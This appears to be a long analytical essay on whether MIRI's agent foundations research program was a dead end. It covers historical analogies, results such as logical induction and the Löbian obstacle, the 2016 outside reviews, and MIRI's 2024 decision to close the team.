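William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed in 1867 that atoms are tiny vortex rings, like smoke rings, in a perfect fluid that fills all space. The theory relied on the fluid's motion and needed no special forces. Hermann von Helmholtz had proved that vortices in a frictionless fluid can be neither created nor destroyed, which would explain why atoms are permanent. The rings' vibrations might explain why each element emits light of particular colours.

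*The Vortex Atom* (Kragh 2002) recounts how the vortex atom theory attracted some of the best physicists in Britain for about thirty years and then faded away. Kelvin spent years trying to prove that a vortex ring is stable, but concluded that it is not. He gave up the theory around 1887, partly because of this and partly because it could not account for gravity or magnetism. J. J. Thomson, who later discovered the electron, had quietly abandoned it by 1890. William Hicks was still developing the theory in 1898, but Kragh knows of no one who did so afterwards.

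Physicists abandoned the vortex atom theory although no experiment had refuted it. In 1896 George FitzGerald noted that, in the simplest version of the theory, a mercury atom should have about 2,800 times the volume of a hydrogen atom, which was plainly wrong. But the theory allowed many other shapes, so he suggested thicker rings or worm-like vortices. Kragh considers the theory so flexible that it was practically impossible to falsify, and attributes its end, which he calls "abandonment by exhaustion", to a persistent lack of progress.

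Some of the work on the vortex theory of atoms proved useful elsewhere. Peter Guthrie Tait's study of knotted vortices remains important in the mathematics of knots, and J. J. Thomson reused his vortex calculations in his model of an atom made of electrons. But physicists never returned to the idea that atoms are vortices in a fluid. An agenda can be a dead end even if nobody ever refutes it, so the absence of a refutation is a poor reason to think that agent foundations must be sound.

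### Could anyone have told the two apart?

At the time, the two declines looked much alike. Leading researchers left after years of failure, a few stayed, and a rival theory was doing better. Defenders of both programmes also gave the same excuse, that the mathematics wasn't ready. Hicks argued in 1895 that nobody could test the vortex theory properly until mathematicians had developed it further. In 1970 Rosenblatt's colleague David Block wrote that multilayer perceptrons might prove rich in possibilities "once the mathematical tools become available". Block was right and Hicks was wrong, so the excuse is weak evidence either way.

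The obstacles were different, though. By 1961 researchers knew that a network with enough layers could represent any logical function, and they could write down weights that solved "exclusive or". They lacked a general way for the network to learn such weights. Kelvin's difficulty concerned the permanence of the vortex ring, which was the main reason for believing in vortex atoms. If the rings were unstable, better mathematics would only confirm that the theory failed.

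The two programmes also had different records of success. Perceptrons did learn, within limits their inventors understood, and Widrow's learning algorithm later cancelled echoes on telephone lines. The vortex theorists could not calculate the properties of even a hydrogen atom. When they met a contradiction, they changed the shape of the vortex, and the change rarely led to a new prediction they could check.

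These differences are easier to see in hindsight. In 1962 Rosenblatt listed fifteen open problems, including how a perceptron could separate a figure from its background, on which he admitted little progress. A sceptic could reasonably have compared that list with the troubles of the vortex atom. Suitable weights were known to exist, which was a reason to keep some people working on neural networks, but nobody could have predicted from that that a training method would arrive in the 1980s.

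An earlier method might not have rescued the field either. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the perceptron controversy* argues that neural networks would have been too expensive in those years. Ordinary computers saved on costly silicon by reusing one small processor, whereas neural network hardware needed a great many connections at once. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, similarly told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless at the time. On this view, the researchers who left were right about the next decade or two, even though the approach was sound.

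Two cases can't show how often abandoned agendas recover, and famous cases are a biased sample. People remember neural networks because they came back. Suppose 5 out of 100 abandoned agendas revive and all 5 become famous, but only 5 of the other 95 do. Half of the famous cases would then be revivals, although only 5% of all abandoned agendas revived. The vortex atom might also have been forgotten if its inventor had been less eminent.

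There is also a bias in the other direction. A sound agenda that everyone abandons and nobody tries again looks exactly like a dead end. The rate of revival therefore gives only a minimum for the share of abandoned agendas that were sound.

### Why the people who leave may be right

Researchers who leave a small field often know it better than anyone else. They have tried the obvious approaches, and many of their failures are never published. Widrow helped invent one of the main learning algorithms for neural networks, and few people could better judge how hard it would be to extend. An outsider who thinks Widrow gave up too early has to explain what Widrow missed.

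Researchers who leave a programme also give up expertise and sometimes a reputation. Their judgement against the programme is more credible because it goes against their own interests. Kelvin had reason to defend the vortex atom, which was his own idea, but wrote that he abandoned it "with great regret". Such a judgement is weaker evidence if the researcher had a better-paid job to go to.

The people who remain in a declining field are a biased sample, because those with the most doubts tend to leave first. Opinion within the field can therefore become more favourable as it shrinks, even if nobody changes their mind. A funder who consulted only the active vortex theorists in 1895 would have heard mostly from Hicks, who was more a mathematician than a physicist and to whom the theory's poor empirical record mattered less than it did to Kelvin.

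All this is a strong reason to take it seriously when experienced researchers leave because of the work itself. In terms of the earlier calculation, such departures are much more likely if an agenda is a dead end than if it is sound, and several independent ones could outweigh a lot of optimism from outsiders. By contrast, Marvin Denicoff, who funded research at the Office of Naval Research, had lost count of the scientists who told him they needed just one more year and another million dollars.

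But researchers decide whether to leave a field by comparing it with the alternatives, so they can leave a sound agenda because another looks better. Widrow, for example, left neural networks that weren't working for adaptive antennas that were. J. J. Thomson had stopped working on vortex atoms by 1890, yet in 1898 he still described a vortex explanation of matter as "the goal at which to aim". Nils Nilsson left neural networks with the rest of the SRI group because he thought they had gone about as far as they could, but he told Olazaran that he had still expected neural networks to be useful one day. Neither Thomson's nor Nilsson's departure revealed his view of the field's long-term prospects, which turned out to be wrong in Thomson's case and right in Nilsson's.

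## What did agent foundations produce, and what did it leave unsolved?

Agent foundations produced one major theorem, on logical induction, and some smaller results, but no method that engineers use to align AI systems. Researchers have since stated several of the original problems exactly and solved a few for an idealised reasoner with no practical limit on computing time, but they have solved none in a way that would work in a real machine. How much this counts against the agenda depends on how quickly such a small group could have been expected to succeed.

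### Logical induction

Of the six original problems, logical uncertainty has the most complete answer. Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics, because if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of the sum, even before calculating the digit.

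*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced perfect consistency with a weaker standard, described as a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. Every day a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements, the reasoner sets new prices, and traders buy or sell at those prices. A trader is any program that works out its orders for day *n* in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*.

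The value of a trader's holdings depends on which statements turn out to be true. On each day, the holdings have a value in every possible world, where a world is any assignment of true and false that fits the statements proved by then. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all such worlds, have a lower limit but no upper limit, which means the trader risks a fixed sum and can gain without bound. The logical induction criterion requires that no trader exploits the market.

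This rules out a great deal of bad reasoning. If the price of a share swung forever between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy one share at 40, sell it at 60 and repeat. The trader would gain 20 cents each time without ever risking more than the price of one share. In a market that meets the criterion, then, every price must settle down. Similar arguments yield further guarantees:

- In the limit, the probabilities are logically consistent. Theorems have probability 1 and statements that the prover can refute have probability 0.
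- A statement that the prover can neither prove nor refute ends up strictly between 0 and 1.
- If an efficient program generates an endless list of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches $1 as *n* grows, however long the proofs take.
- Where there is no efficient way to predict the answers, the reasoner learns the right frequency. It gives about a 10% probability to a distant digit of π being a 7, for example.
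- The reasoner learns to trust its future probabilities more than its present ones.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists twelve properties that various writers had wanted from such a reasoner. The researchers built theirs to satisfy only two, that a program can compute its probabilities and that efficient traders cannot exploit them. The other ten followed without the researchers having to add them separately. This is the best evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is.

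"Logical Induction" also gives an algorithm that meets the criterion. It lists every efficient trader, gives each one a budget, and merges them into a single fund in which traders further down the list count for less. On day *n*, the algorithm finds prices at which the fund can gain at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The fund's total gain can therefore never exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. If any trader could exploit the market, the fund could too, so no trader can.

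Suitable prices always exist as long as each trader's orders vary continuously with the price. Without this condition, no price would be stable for a statement such as "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents", because traders would buy at any price under 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or more.

This algorithm is impractical because it finds its prices by brute force, trying one list of possible prices after another until one works. Better engineering might speed up the search, but every logical inductor would still have a second problem, which is that no program can calculate how long its prices take to settle.

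To see why, suppose a program could calculate, for any theorem and any margin, a deadline after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. Anyone could then find out whether a statement is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking the price against the deadlines for smaller and smaller margins. If the statement is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, its price settles below $1, so for a small enough margin the price will still be outside the margin after the deadline. This would be a general method for deciding what is provable, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such method exists.

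A user who sees a price of 60 cents therefore can't tell whether it is close to its final value or about to fall sharply. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". They compared their work to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which is even less practical because no program can compute its predictions. Solomonoff's basic idea, to consult many predictors, reward accuracy and penalise complexity, is now common in machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested testing whether a small market of very fast traders would learn logical patterns in practice.

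Their algorithm also can't prioritize an important question, and it doesn't choose actions. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, worked with Demski on a related theory for agents that choose actions. Such an agent keeps testing strategies and follows those that yield the predicted rewards. Their theory is one of the clearer cases of researchers outside MIRI building on logical induction.

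### Why an agent cannot vouch for its successor

MIRI's question about trust in successor systems has proved harder. An agent might build a similar or better agent, which builds another, and so on. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, if all these agents reason in the same formal system, trusting the later ones means being able to prove that whatever they conclude is true. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of MIRI explained why an agent cannot prove this, and called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

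Let *T* be a formal system that includes arithmetic. The first agent takes an action only if it can prove in *T* that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system.

1. The first agent can't predict what a smarter agent will do, so it needs a general proof that covers any action *b* the successor might take.
2. It can read the successor's design. It can therefore prove that if the successor takes action *b*, then *T* proves that *b* is safe.
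3. To conclude that *b* really is safe, it must also prove that if *T* proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe.
4. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that *T* can prove "if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ*" only if *T* already proves *φ*.
5. The third step therefore works only for actions that the first agent's own system already proves safe, one by one. There is no general proof, and the first agent cannot approve the successor.

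Löb's theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves "if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ*", and add to *T* the assumption that *φ* is false. The enlarged system can prove that *T* does not prove *φ*. It thereby proves its own consistency, because the added assumption contradicts *T* only if *T* proves *φ*. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must be inconsistent, so *T* proves *φ*.

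The obstacle can stop the first agent from building a safe successor only because the agent can't establish that its own standard of proof is reliable.

One repair is to give the first agent an extra axiom stating that whatever *T* proves is true. The agent can then approve a successor that uses *T*. But the successor lacks the axiom, so it can approve only something weaker than itself. An agent that starts with a hundred such axioms, each stating that whatever the system below it proves is true, runs out of them after a hundred generations.

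When the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had MIRI's papers assessed in 2016, a reviewer suggested this repair, as well as agents made of modules that they could improve one at a time. Soares (2016) replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that MIRI had tried a modular approach without success. A finite supply of axioms would help in a sense, but MIRI had no plan to build agents that run on arithmetic. It wanted to know why the best available models of reasoning break down when they reason about themselves.

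The same reviewer doubted that the obstacle would affect real AI systems, which would probably use logic where it helps without proving every action safe. A second reviewer thought it probably wasn't a problem for probabilistic reasoners that judge their own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use. Soares agreed that a principled form of probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid the problem. But he argued that if a system's heuristics approximate something that can't work, they probably won't work very well either.

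Logical induction supports the hope for probabilistic reasoning, because a logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs. But it has no goals, so this result doesn't show when an agent will leave its own goals alone. Demski's recent work is about that question. His project description, *Seeking Collaborators*, defines a set of properties as tiling if an agent will avoid any modification that changes them when both it and its successor have them. Demski considers self-trust the bottleneck.

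In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport prove a tiling theorem for agents that reason with probabilities. Under their assumptions, the agent never expects to do better by modifying itself. But they assume, among other things, that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning it knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A real agent would not know all of these consequences, especially when judging a successor smarter than itself.

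*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes part of this by showing that if the agent's estimate of its best future choice is off by up to *ε*, modifying itself can look better by at most *ε*. The error doesn't grow along the way. But the agent would end up trusting itself fully only if the error shrank to zero as it learned, for every modification it might consider, and the argument doesn't show that this happens.

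In James Payor's small tiling result from May 2025, the agent instead proves that safety proofs will exist in the future, and doesn't try to prove safety directly. The agent therefore no longer has to infer "it is true" from "*T* proves it", which was the third step above. Anyone who relies on the agent still has to make that inference.

### Decisions, values and correction

The best-known product of MIRI's work on decision theory is functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017. An agent following it chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, counting every place where the same procedure runs, rather than considering only what its own action will cause. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself because it knows that both players will make the same choice.

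To apply the theory in general, the agent must still work out what would follow if its program gave an output that it does not give. That supposition is logically impossible, and anything follows from a logical impossibility. Yet people reason about such cases all the time. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, although the theorem was true. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that a logical inductor would have reasonable beliefs about such suppositions until the prover ruled them out, but they could not guarantee it, and this is still the main gap in the theory.

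Philosophers have taken functional decision theory seriously enough to publish and criticise it. The *Journal of Philosophy* printed a defence by Ben Levinstein and Soares in 2020. A year earlier, William MacAskill had objected with a case in which a predictor who is almost never wrong leaves an agent two boxes. The predictor puts a bomb in the left box only after predicting that the agent will take the right one, which costs $100. The agent learns from a note that the bomb is in the left box. Functional decision theory still recommends the left box, since an agent disposed to take it would almost never find a bomb there. MacAskill thinks it is plainly wrong to choose certain death over losing $100. Defenders reply that agents with this disposition do better on average, so the dispute is partly about whether to judge a choice or a policy.

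Löb's theorem, which blocks self-trust, can help programs cooperate. Suppose two different programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. If there is a proof that both cooperate, both programs find it and cooperate. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. Neither program can be exploited, because if the other program always betrays, there is no proof that it will cooperate. In 2016 Andrew Critch extended this result to programs that can search only for proofs of limited length. Soares counts it among the most interesting things MIRI found, and describes such results as "low-hanging fruit on strange branches".

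Results on value learning have been mostly negative. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to infer what someone wants from what they do. A person who takes an umbrella may want to stay dry and be good at it, or want to get wet and be perfectly bad at it. Both explanations fit the behaviour exactly and are about equally simple. A system that learns values therefore needs another assumption about how people make mistakes, and nobody has found one that is clearly right. Researchers have proved a few theorems about parts of the corrigibility problem, but it has no accepted solution.

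### Agents inside the worlds they model

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, only considers environments less powerful than itself, so it can't allow for the possibility that its world contains another AIXI. In 2015 Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano removed this limit with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers questions about what a program will probably do, even if the program can consult the same oracle.

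This seems to create a paradox, because a program could query the oracle about its own next action and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids the paradox by sometimes answering at random. If it predicts each action half the time, the program also takes each action half the time, so the oracle is not wrong. Agents with such an oracle can reason about other agents as powerful as themselves.

Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles in 2016 to solve the grain of truth problem, which game theorists had studied since the early 1990s. A player learns to predict the others only if they gave some probability to the others' actual strategies at the start. The problem is to find a broad class of strategies that includes the best responses of players who believe everyone's strategy comes from that class. Previously, only small classes were known to have this property.

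Cole Wyeth and Hutter returned to the problem with Leike and Taylor in 2025. Their class of strategies includes every computable one, along with the best responses to any reasonable beliefs about the class. Players in an unknown game converge on an approximate equilibrium if they pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to their belief in it, and act on it for a while. The solution is limit-computable, which means a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. Nobody can generally tell when the guesses have settled, a weakness that logical induction shares.

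In another 2025 paper, Wyeth and Hutter examined how AIXI is said to fail when it is part of its own environment. Earlier claims about these failures were mostly informal. Wyeth and Hutter defined the failures exactly and proved that they occur in a version of AIXI that tries to predict its own actions as well as its observations. They then assessed how far later variants had got towards a theory of embedded agency. Their paper gives anyone who proposes such a theory a definite list of failures to avoid, though it doesn't supply the theory itself.

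Garrabrant tried to describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between them and the world. A Cartesian frame, which he introduced in 2020, consists of a set of choices for the agent, a set of possibilities for the environment, and a rule that assigns an outcome to each pair. The same world has many frames, so a football team can be the agent in one frame and a single player can be the agent in another, with the teammates as part of the environment. Garrabrant used frames to define what an agent can ensure, prevent or control, and to compare agents at different scales. But frames don't show how to find the agents in a physical system, such as a trained neural network.

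Garrabrant's finite factored sets, from 2021, are a way to infer the order of events from probabilities. Suppose a light is on 80% of the time and a sensor reports its state correctly 90% of the time, whether or not the light is on. Whether the sensor is right is then independent of the light but correlated with the reading, because "on" readings are right more often than "off" readings. The light and whether the sensor is right behave like independent factors, and the reading depends on both. Under Garrabrant's theory, this implies that the light comes before the reading.

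Judea Pearl's standard approach to causal inference can't reach this conclusion from the light and the reading alone, because it starts from a given list of variables. Garrabrant's method also includes variables built from those, such as whether the light and the reading agree. Nobody has turned this into a practical tool for large systems, where the number of possible combinations is enormous. Garrabrant and several co-authors have since extended the approach to causes at different levels of abstraction.

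### New theories of concepts and learning

Some of the most active work since 2025 concerns concepts. If an AI system describes the world in terms that people don't share, they may be unable to give it a goal that it will interpret correctly. Wentworth and Lorell developed the theory of natural latents to work out when one observer's concepts must translate into another's. A natural latent is a hidden variable that meets two conditions. The parts of the data are independent of one another once the variable is known, and the variable can still be worked out when any one part is missing. The temperature of a gas roughly meets both conditions, since anyone can measure it in either half of a container, and knowing it removes nearly all the connection between distant molecules.

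In September 2025 they proved that such a variable translates into the terms of another observer who makes the same predictions, as long as the parts are also independent given the other observer's hidden variables. The result still holds if the conditions are slightly off. It does not show that human values, or the concepts inside a language model, meet the conditions.

Sam Eisenstat's condensation theory, also from 2025, starts from data compression. It concerns ways of storing information so that answering a question about any part of the data requires reading as little as possible. Eisenstat proved that any two sufficiently efficient ways of doing this must have closely matching contents. This is another reason to think that different minds might arrive at similar concepts, but again only if they organise information efficiently in this sense.

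Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism addresses a different weakness of standard learning theories, which usually assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly true. An agent smaller than its world can't count on that. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave part of the world undescribed. It gives a set of probability distributions for each decision, and the agent judges each decision by the worst distribution in its set.

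In April 2025 Alexander Appel and Kosoy proved regret bounds for such agents. Regret is the total reward an agent loses because it has to learn which hypothesis is true. If regret over *N* decisions grows like √*N*, for example, the average loss per decision falls towards zero. Appel and Kosoy characterised the problems in which regret grows no faster than *N* raised to some power less than 1, and improved on the best known bounds in two special cases. They did not address how much computation the agent would need.

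Infra-Bayesian regret bounds have the clearest link to mainstream research, since Appel and Kosoy presented them at a leading conference on learning theory and one of the special cases came from other researchers. There is little other sign yet that outsiders are using these results. The follow-up work listed on *Agent foundations*, a forum's index, includes Brittany Gelb's tutorials on infra-Bayesianism, Marcus Ogren's extension of it, and Demski's comparison of Payor's methods with Löb's. But such an index would miss most academic work, and many of the results are only about a year old.

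The practical use of agent foundations is still a hope. Demski mentors junior researchers at MATS, an AI safety training programme. His MATS profile, *Abram Demski*, says that if the research goes well, it would produce advice for engineers, including those who work on language models. Meanwhile, he is trying to guess that advice so that others can test it sooner.

### What outside reviewers thought

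The most thorough outside assessment came in 2016 from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It asked four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review work that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months. One programme officer, Daniel Dewey, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". According to Open Philanthropy's summary, its advisers thought an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce all five results in one to three years. The main exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who had programmed a limited form of self-trust into a theorem prover. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done this, but noted that Fallenstein and Kumar hadn't yet tried it on a program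 that modifies itself.

The advisers also generally didn't think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks from advanced AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years. It called its judgement of the agenda's relevance particularly tentative, and noted that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these issues longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

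One internal reviewer objected that a long-run guarantee is little evidence that a particular system is behaving reasonably now. The same objection applies to much of the later theory. A system can be confidently wrong before it finds the patterns it is guaranteed to find eventually, and it can miss a pattern and still be safe if it is appropriately uncertain. The reviewer preferred work such as double Q-learning, which corrected a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how well its actions would turn out. Soares replied that machine learning researchers were already well placed to do that kind of work. He thought the deeper disagreement was about how hard it would be to align very capable systems without a principled understanding of their reasoning.

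The review has two large gaps. No external reviewer assessed logical induction, because MIRI hadn't written it up and had asked for confidentiality, so only Dewey and Christiano saw a presentation of it. The selection also left out the solution to the grain of truth problem, which Soares thought more likely to impress outsiders than any of the four papers the reviewers read. Open Philanthropy had also asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, to judge what additional hires would contribute.

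Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) announced a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. By then a respected machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research overall, but had become more confident that it might prove extremely valuable.

Soares had predicted lukewarm reviews whether or not MIRI had made real progress, because external reviewers wouldn't have time to learn why the problems mattered. He gave each of the four papers at most a 25% chance of a "good" rating, and gave one only 8%. Yudkowsky added that the most useful ideas would look obvious in hindsight, so a hard proof might be a sign of confusion.

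If they were right, the low marks for difficulty and novelty are weak evidence about the agenda. But this defence doesn't cover every criticism. Soares also wrote that he would be quite surprised if reviewers called one of the papers incorrect, and one reviewer found several problems in its main proof. Taylor later posted clarifications. The defence also doesn't address the doubts about relevance, which came from advisers who knew the field and from Dewey's long conversations with MIRI.

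### How much should eleven years without success count?

MIRI made technical research its main focus in 2013 and closed its agent foundations team in 2024. In those eleven years it did not produce the theory it wanted. That would certainly have happened if the agenda was a dead end, but a sound agenda might also have needed more than eleven years.

Suppose a sound agenda succeeds at a constant rate of *r* per year. Its chance of going *t* years without success is *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>. For someone who starts with even odds, the probability that the agenda is sound after *t* years without success is *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>).

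| Yearly rate of success if sound | Time needed for an even chance of success | Chance of no success in eleven years | Belief that the agenda is sound afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 years | 33% | 25% |
| 0.05 | 14 years | 58% | 37% |
| 0.02 | 35 years | 80% | 45% |
| 0.01 | 69 years | 90% | 47% |

A lack of success is therefore strong evidence only against an agenda that should have succeeded quickly. This also holds if success requires several advances in a row. If a sound agenda needs three advances that take five years each on average, it has a 62% chance of being unfinished after eleven years. If it needs only one advance that takes fifteen years on average, the chance is 48%.

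MIRI's researchers don't seem to have stated a rate, but their writing suggests a low one. In the comments that Soares published, Yudkowsky said researchers first recognise that a problem is open, then solve it for an agent with unlimited computing power, and "much later" find a version that works with real machine learning. He warned that actual gains in safety "may be a long time coming". Soares was more hopeful about one part of the agenda, extending probability theory to logical uncertainty, which he called "surprisingly tractable".

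Both expectations fit the record fairly well. Logical induction arrived within three years, in the idealised form that Yudkowsky's second stage required. But decision theory, successor trust, corrigibility and value learning have had no comparable success since, even in idealised form. Someone who took logical induction as a sign that similar results on the other problems would soon follow should have become noticeably more pessimistic by 2024.

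The trial was also small. Ten researchers working for eleven years would make 110 researcher-years, and the technical safety field of 2025 does that much work in less than ten weeks. The true figure for MIRI is probably lower. Its expenses in 2015 were $1.65 million, and Soares told Open Philanthropy that a budget of $3–4 million would pay for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones. From 2016 MIRI also split its time between agent foundations and a second agenda on machine learning. Independent researchers and other groups added some work, but not enough to change the scale.

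If a sound agenda needs about 100 researcher-years on average, then 110 researcher-years without success lower a 50% chance that the agenda is sound to 25%, as in the first row of the table. If it needs 1,000, the chance falls only to 47%. A general theory of agency seems more likely to need the larger amount, so MIRI's work was a poor test of whether such a theory exists, though it was a fair test of whether one is easy to find.

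The test is even weaker for anyone with a low opinion of MIRI's researchers. If Open Philanthropy's advisers were right that five of its best results were worth one to three years of a student's unsupervised work, the agenda received much less effective effort than its headcount would lead you to expect. A critic's argument that the research was poor therefore weakens the argument that the silence is damning, and vice versa.

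Defenders face a similar problem, because expecting slower progress makes the lack of a theory weaker evidence against them but also gives them less reason to have expected one in time. If even a sound agenda had a 2% chance of finishing each year, it would have had only a 20% chance of finishing in those eleven years. If it hadn't finished by then, it would need another 35 years for an even chance. Whether that was worth waiting for depended on when powerful AI would arrive.

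## Did MIRI stop because the theory was wrong or because time was short?

MIRI's leaders mostly blamed a lack of time. They also had too little hope for agent foundations to keep supporting it, but they did not say anyone had shown the theory to be unsound. The two reasons are hard to separate, because even a sound agenda loses most of its value if it needs decades and powerful AI seems close.

### What "largely failed" in 2020

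MIRI had changed course several times before 2020. Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. He came to think this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012, it mainly built communities of people interested in reducing existential risk and in reasoning well. It made agent foundations its main research in 2013.

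In 2017 MIRI began a more engineering-heavy programme, which was its largest focus for the next few years. MIRI hoped to find a practical way to build AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the process of small repeated corrections that trains neural networks. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) mentions "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" among the programme's aims. MIRI kept most of this work secret.

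In December 2020 Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said more mildly that MIRI was scaling back the new research because it had made less concrete progress than expected.

In its own summary, MIRI (2020) applied the phrase "largely failed" to its 2017 programme, not to agent foundations. It also named Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, both part of agent foundations, as its most interesting public research of the year. When a LessWrong user described MIRI as giving up on its current approach to agent foundations, a MIRI employee replied that the cuts applied to the 2017 programme and that work on agent foundations and embedded agency would continue.

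The LessWrong user answered that they had meant agent foundations broadly, as any attempt to understand the basics of agency. The 2017 programme arguably was such an attempt, so its failure is some evidence against agent foundations. It's hard to know how strong that evidence is, because Soares didn't know why the programme failed. He thought MIRI might have done the work badly, the subject might be too difficult, or the underlying theory might be flawed. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory.

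Time was already a consideration. Soares wrote that alignment researchers were "working under a deadline", so they should abandon work that was going too slowly and move to projects with a real chance of finishing. An organisation that follows this rule will drop a sound but slow project as readily as a hopeless one.

### From research to policy

Over the next two years MIRI looked for better plans and supported both agent foundations and the 2017 programme on a smaller scale. A MIRI employee explained the policy before the organisation turned to advocacy. MIRI would make sure someone funded any idea with even "a tiny scrap of hope", and would devote the whole organisation to an idea with a "significant amount of hope". Several ideas met the lower standard, but none met the higher one.

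In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its priority. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two language models from OpenAI, had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. Policymakers and the public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. That autumn MIRI asked most of its researchers how many years away they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was, meaning AI that roughly matches human ability across a wide range of tasks. The median answer was nine years. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one researcher answered 52 years.

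Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, explained the change in a January 2024 strategy update, writing that the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Harlan Stewart, who edited MIRI's newsletter, summarised the view as increasing pessimism that humanity would solve alignment in time. At the end of the year, MIRI (2024) wrote that its own research and the field's had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

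These statements covered empirical alignment as well as theory. If they are evidence that theoretical alignment failed, they are also evidence that empirical alignment failed. MIRI thought that most of the field was either working on topics unrelated to the core difficulties or assuming those difficulties away.

According to the update, Soares and Yudkowsky also believed that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at all at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance their own minds first, perhaps by running copies of them on computers, and then leave alignment to the smarter people this produced. One staff member dissented in the same document, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. This person wanted MIRI to use its experience with agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks that could support regulation.

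### Why the team left

In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and "sponsored" it within the organisation. As AI advanced, they had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's senior leaders considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, but decided that parting ways made the most sense. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" in the newsletter.

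One reader was puzzled that MIRI would stop supporting research that might need more time when it was now campaigning for a halt to AI development. The reader reasoned that a halt is useful only if people do something with the extra time. A MIRI employee replied that the organisation still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular". The employee still thought it was good that the research existed.

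This reply is the best evidence that time was not the whole explanation. In its January update, MIRI doubted the whole field and suggested that policy could help by giving researchers more time. Five months later, it was willing to support some alignment research, but not agent foundations.

A shortage of money doesn't explain the decision well. MIRI had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019, and at the end of 2024 it expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years.

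In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) described the closure from the team's side. He had spent much of his research time that year on the discussions that led to it, and then on looking for work. Several people inside and outside MIRI advised him to continue roughly the same research, so he planned to keep studying tiling agents. At least some of his colleagues, then, presumably did not think the theory was a dead end.

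Demski also suggested that secrecy might explain the slow progress. He thought secret research was significantly slower because it gets less feedback than public research, although some people at MIRI disagreed. He also found it hard to see how secret results would do any good. People at MIRI always had the idea that something would happen if researchers found something good enough, but he never knew what. MIRI published part of its agent foundations research, but in 2020 most of its work outside the 2017 programme was also secret by default. If Demski is right, the eleven years tested MIRI's way of working as well as the theory.

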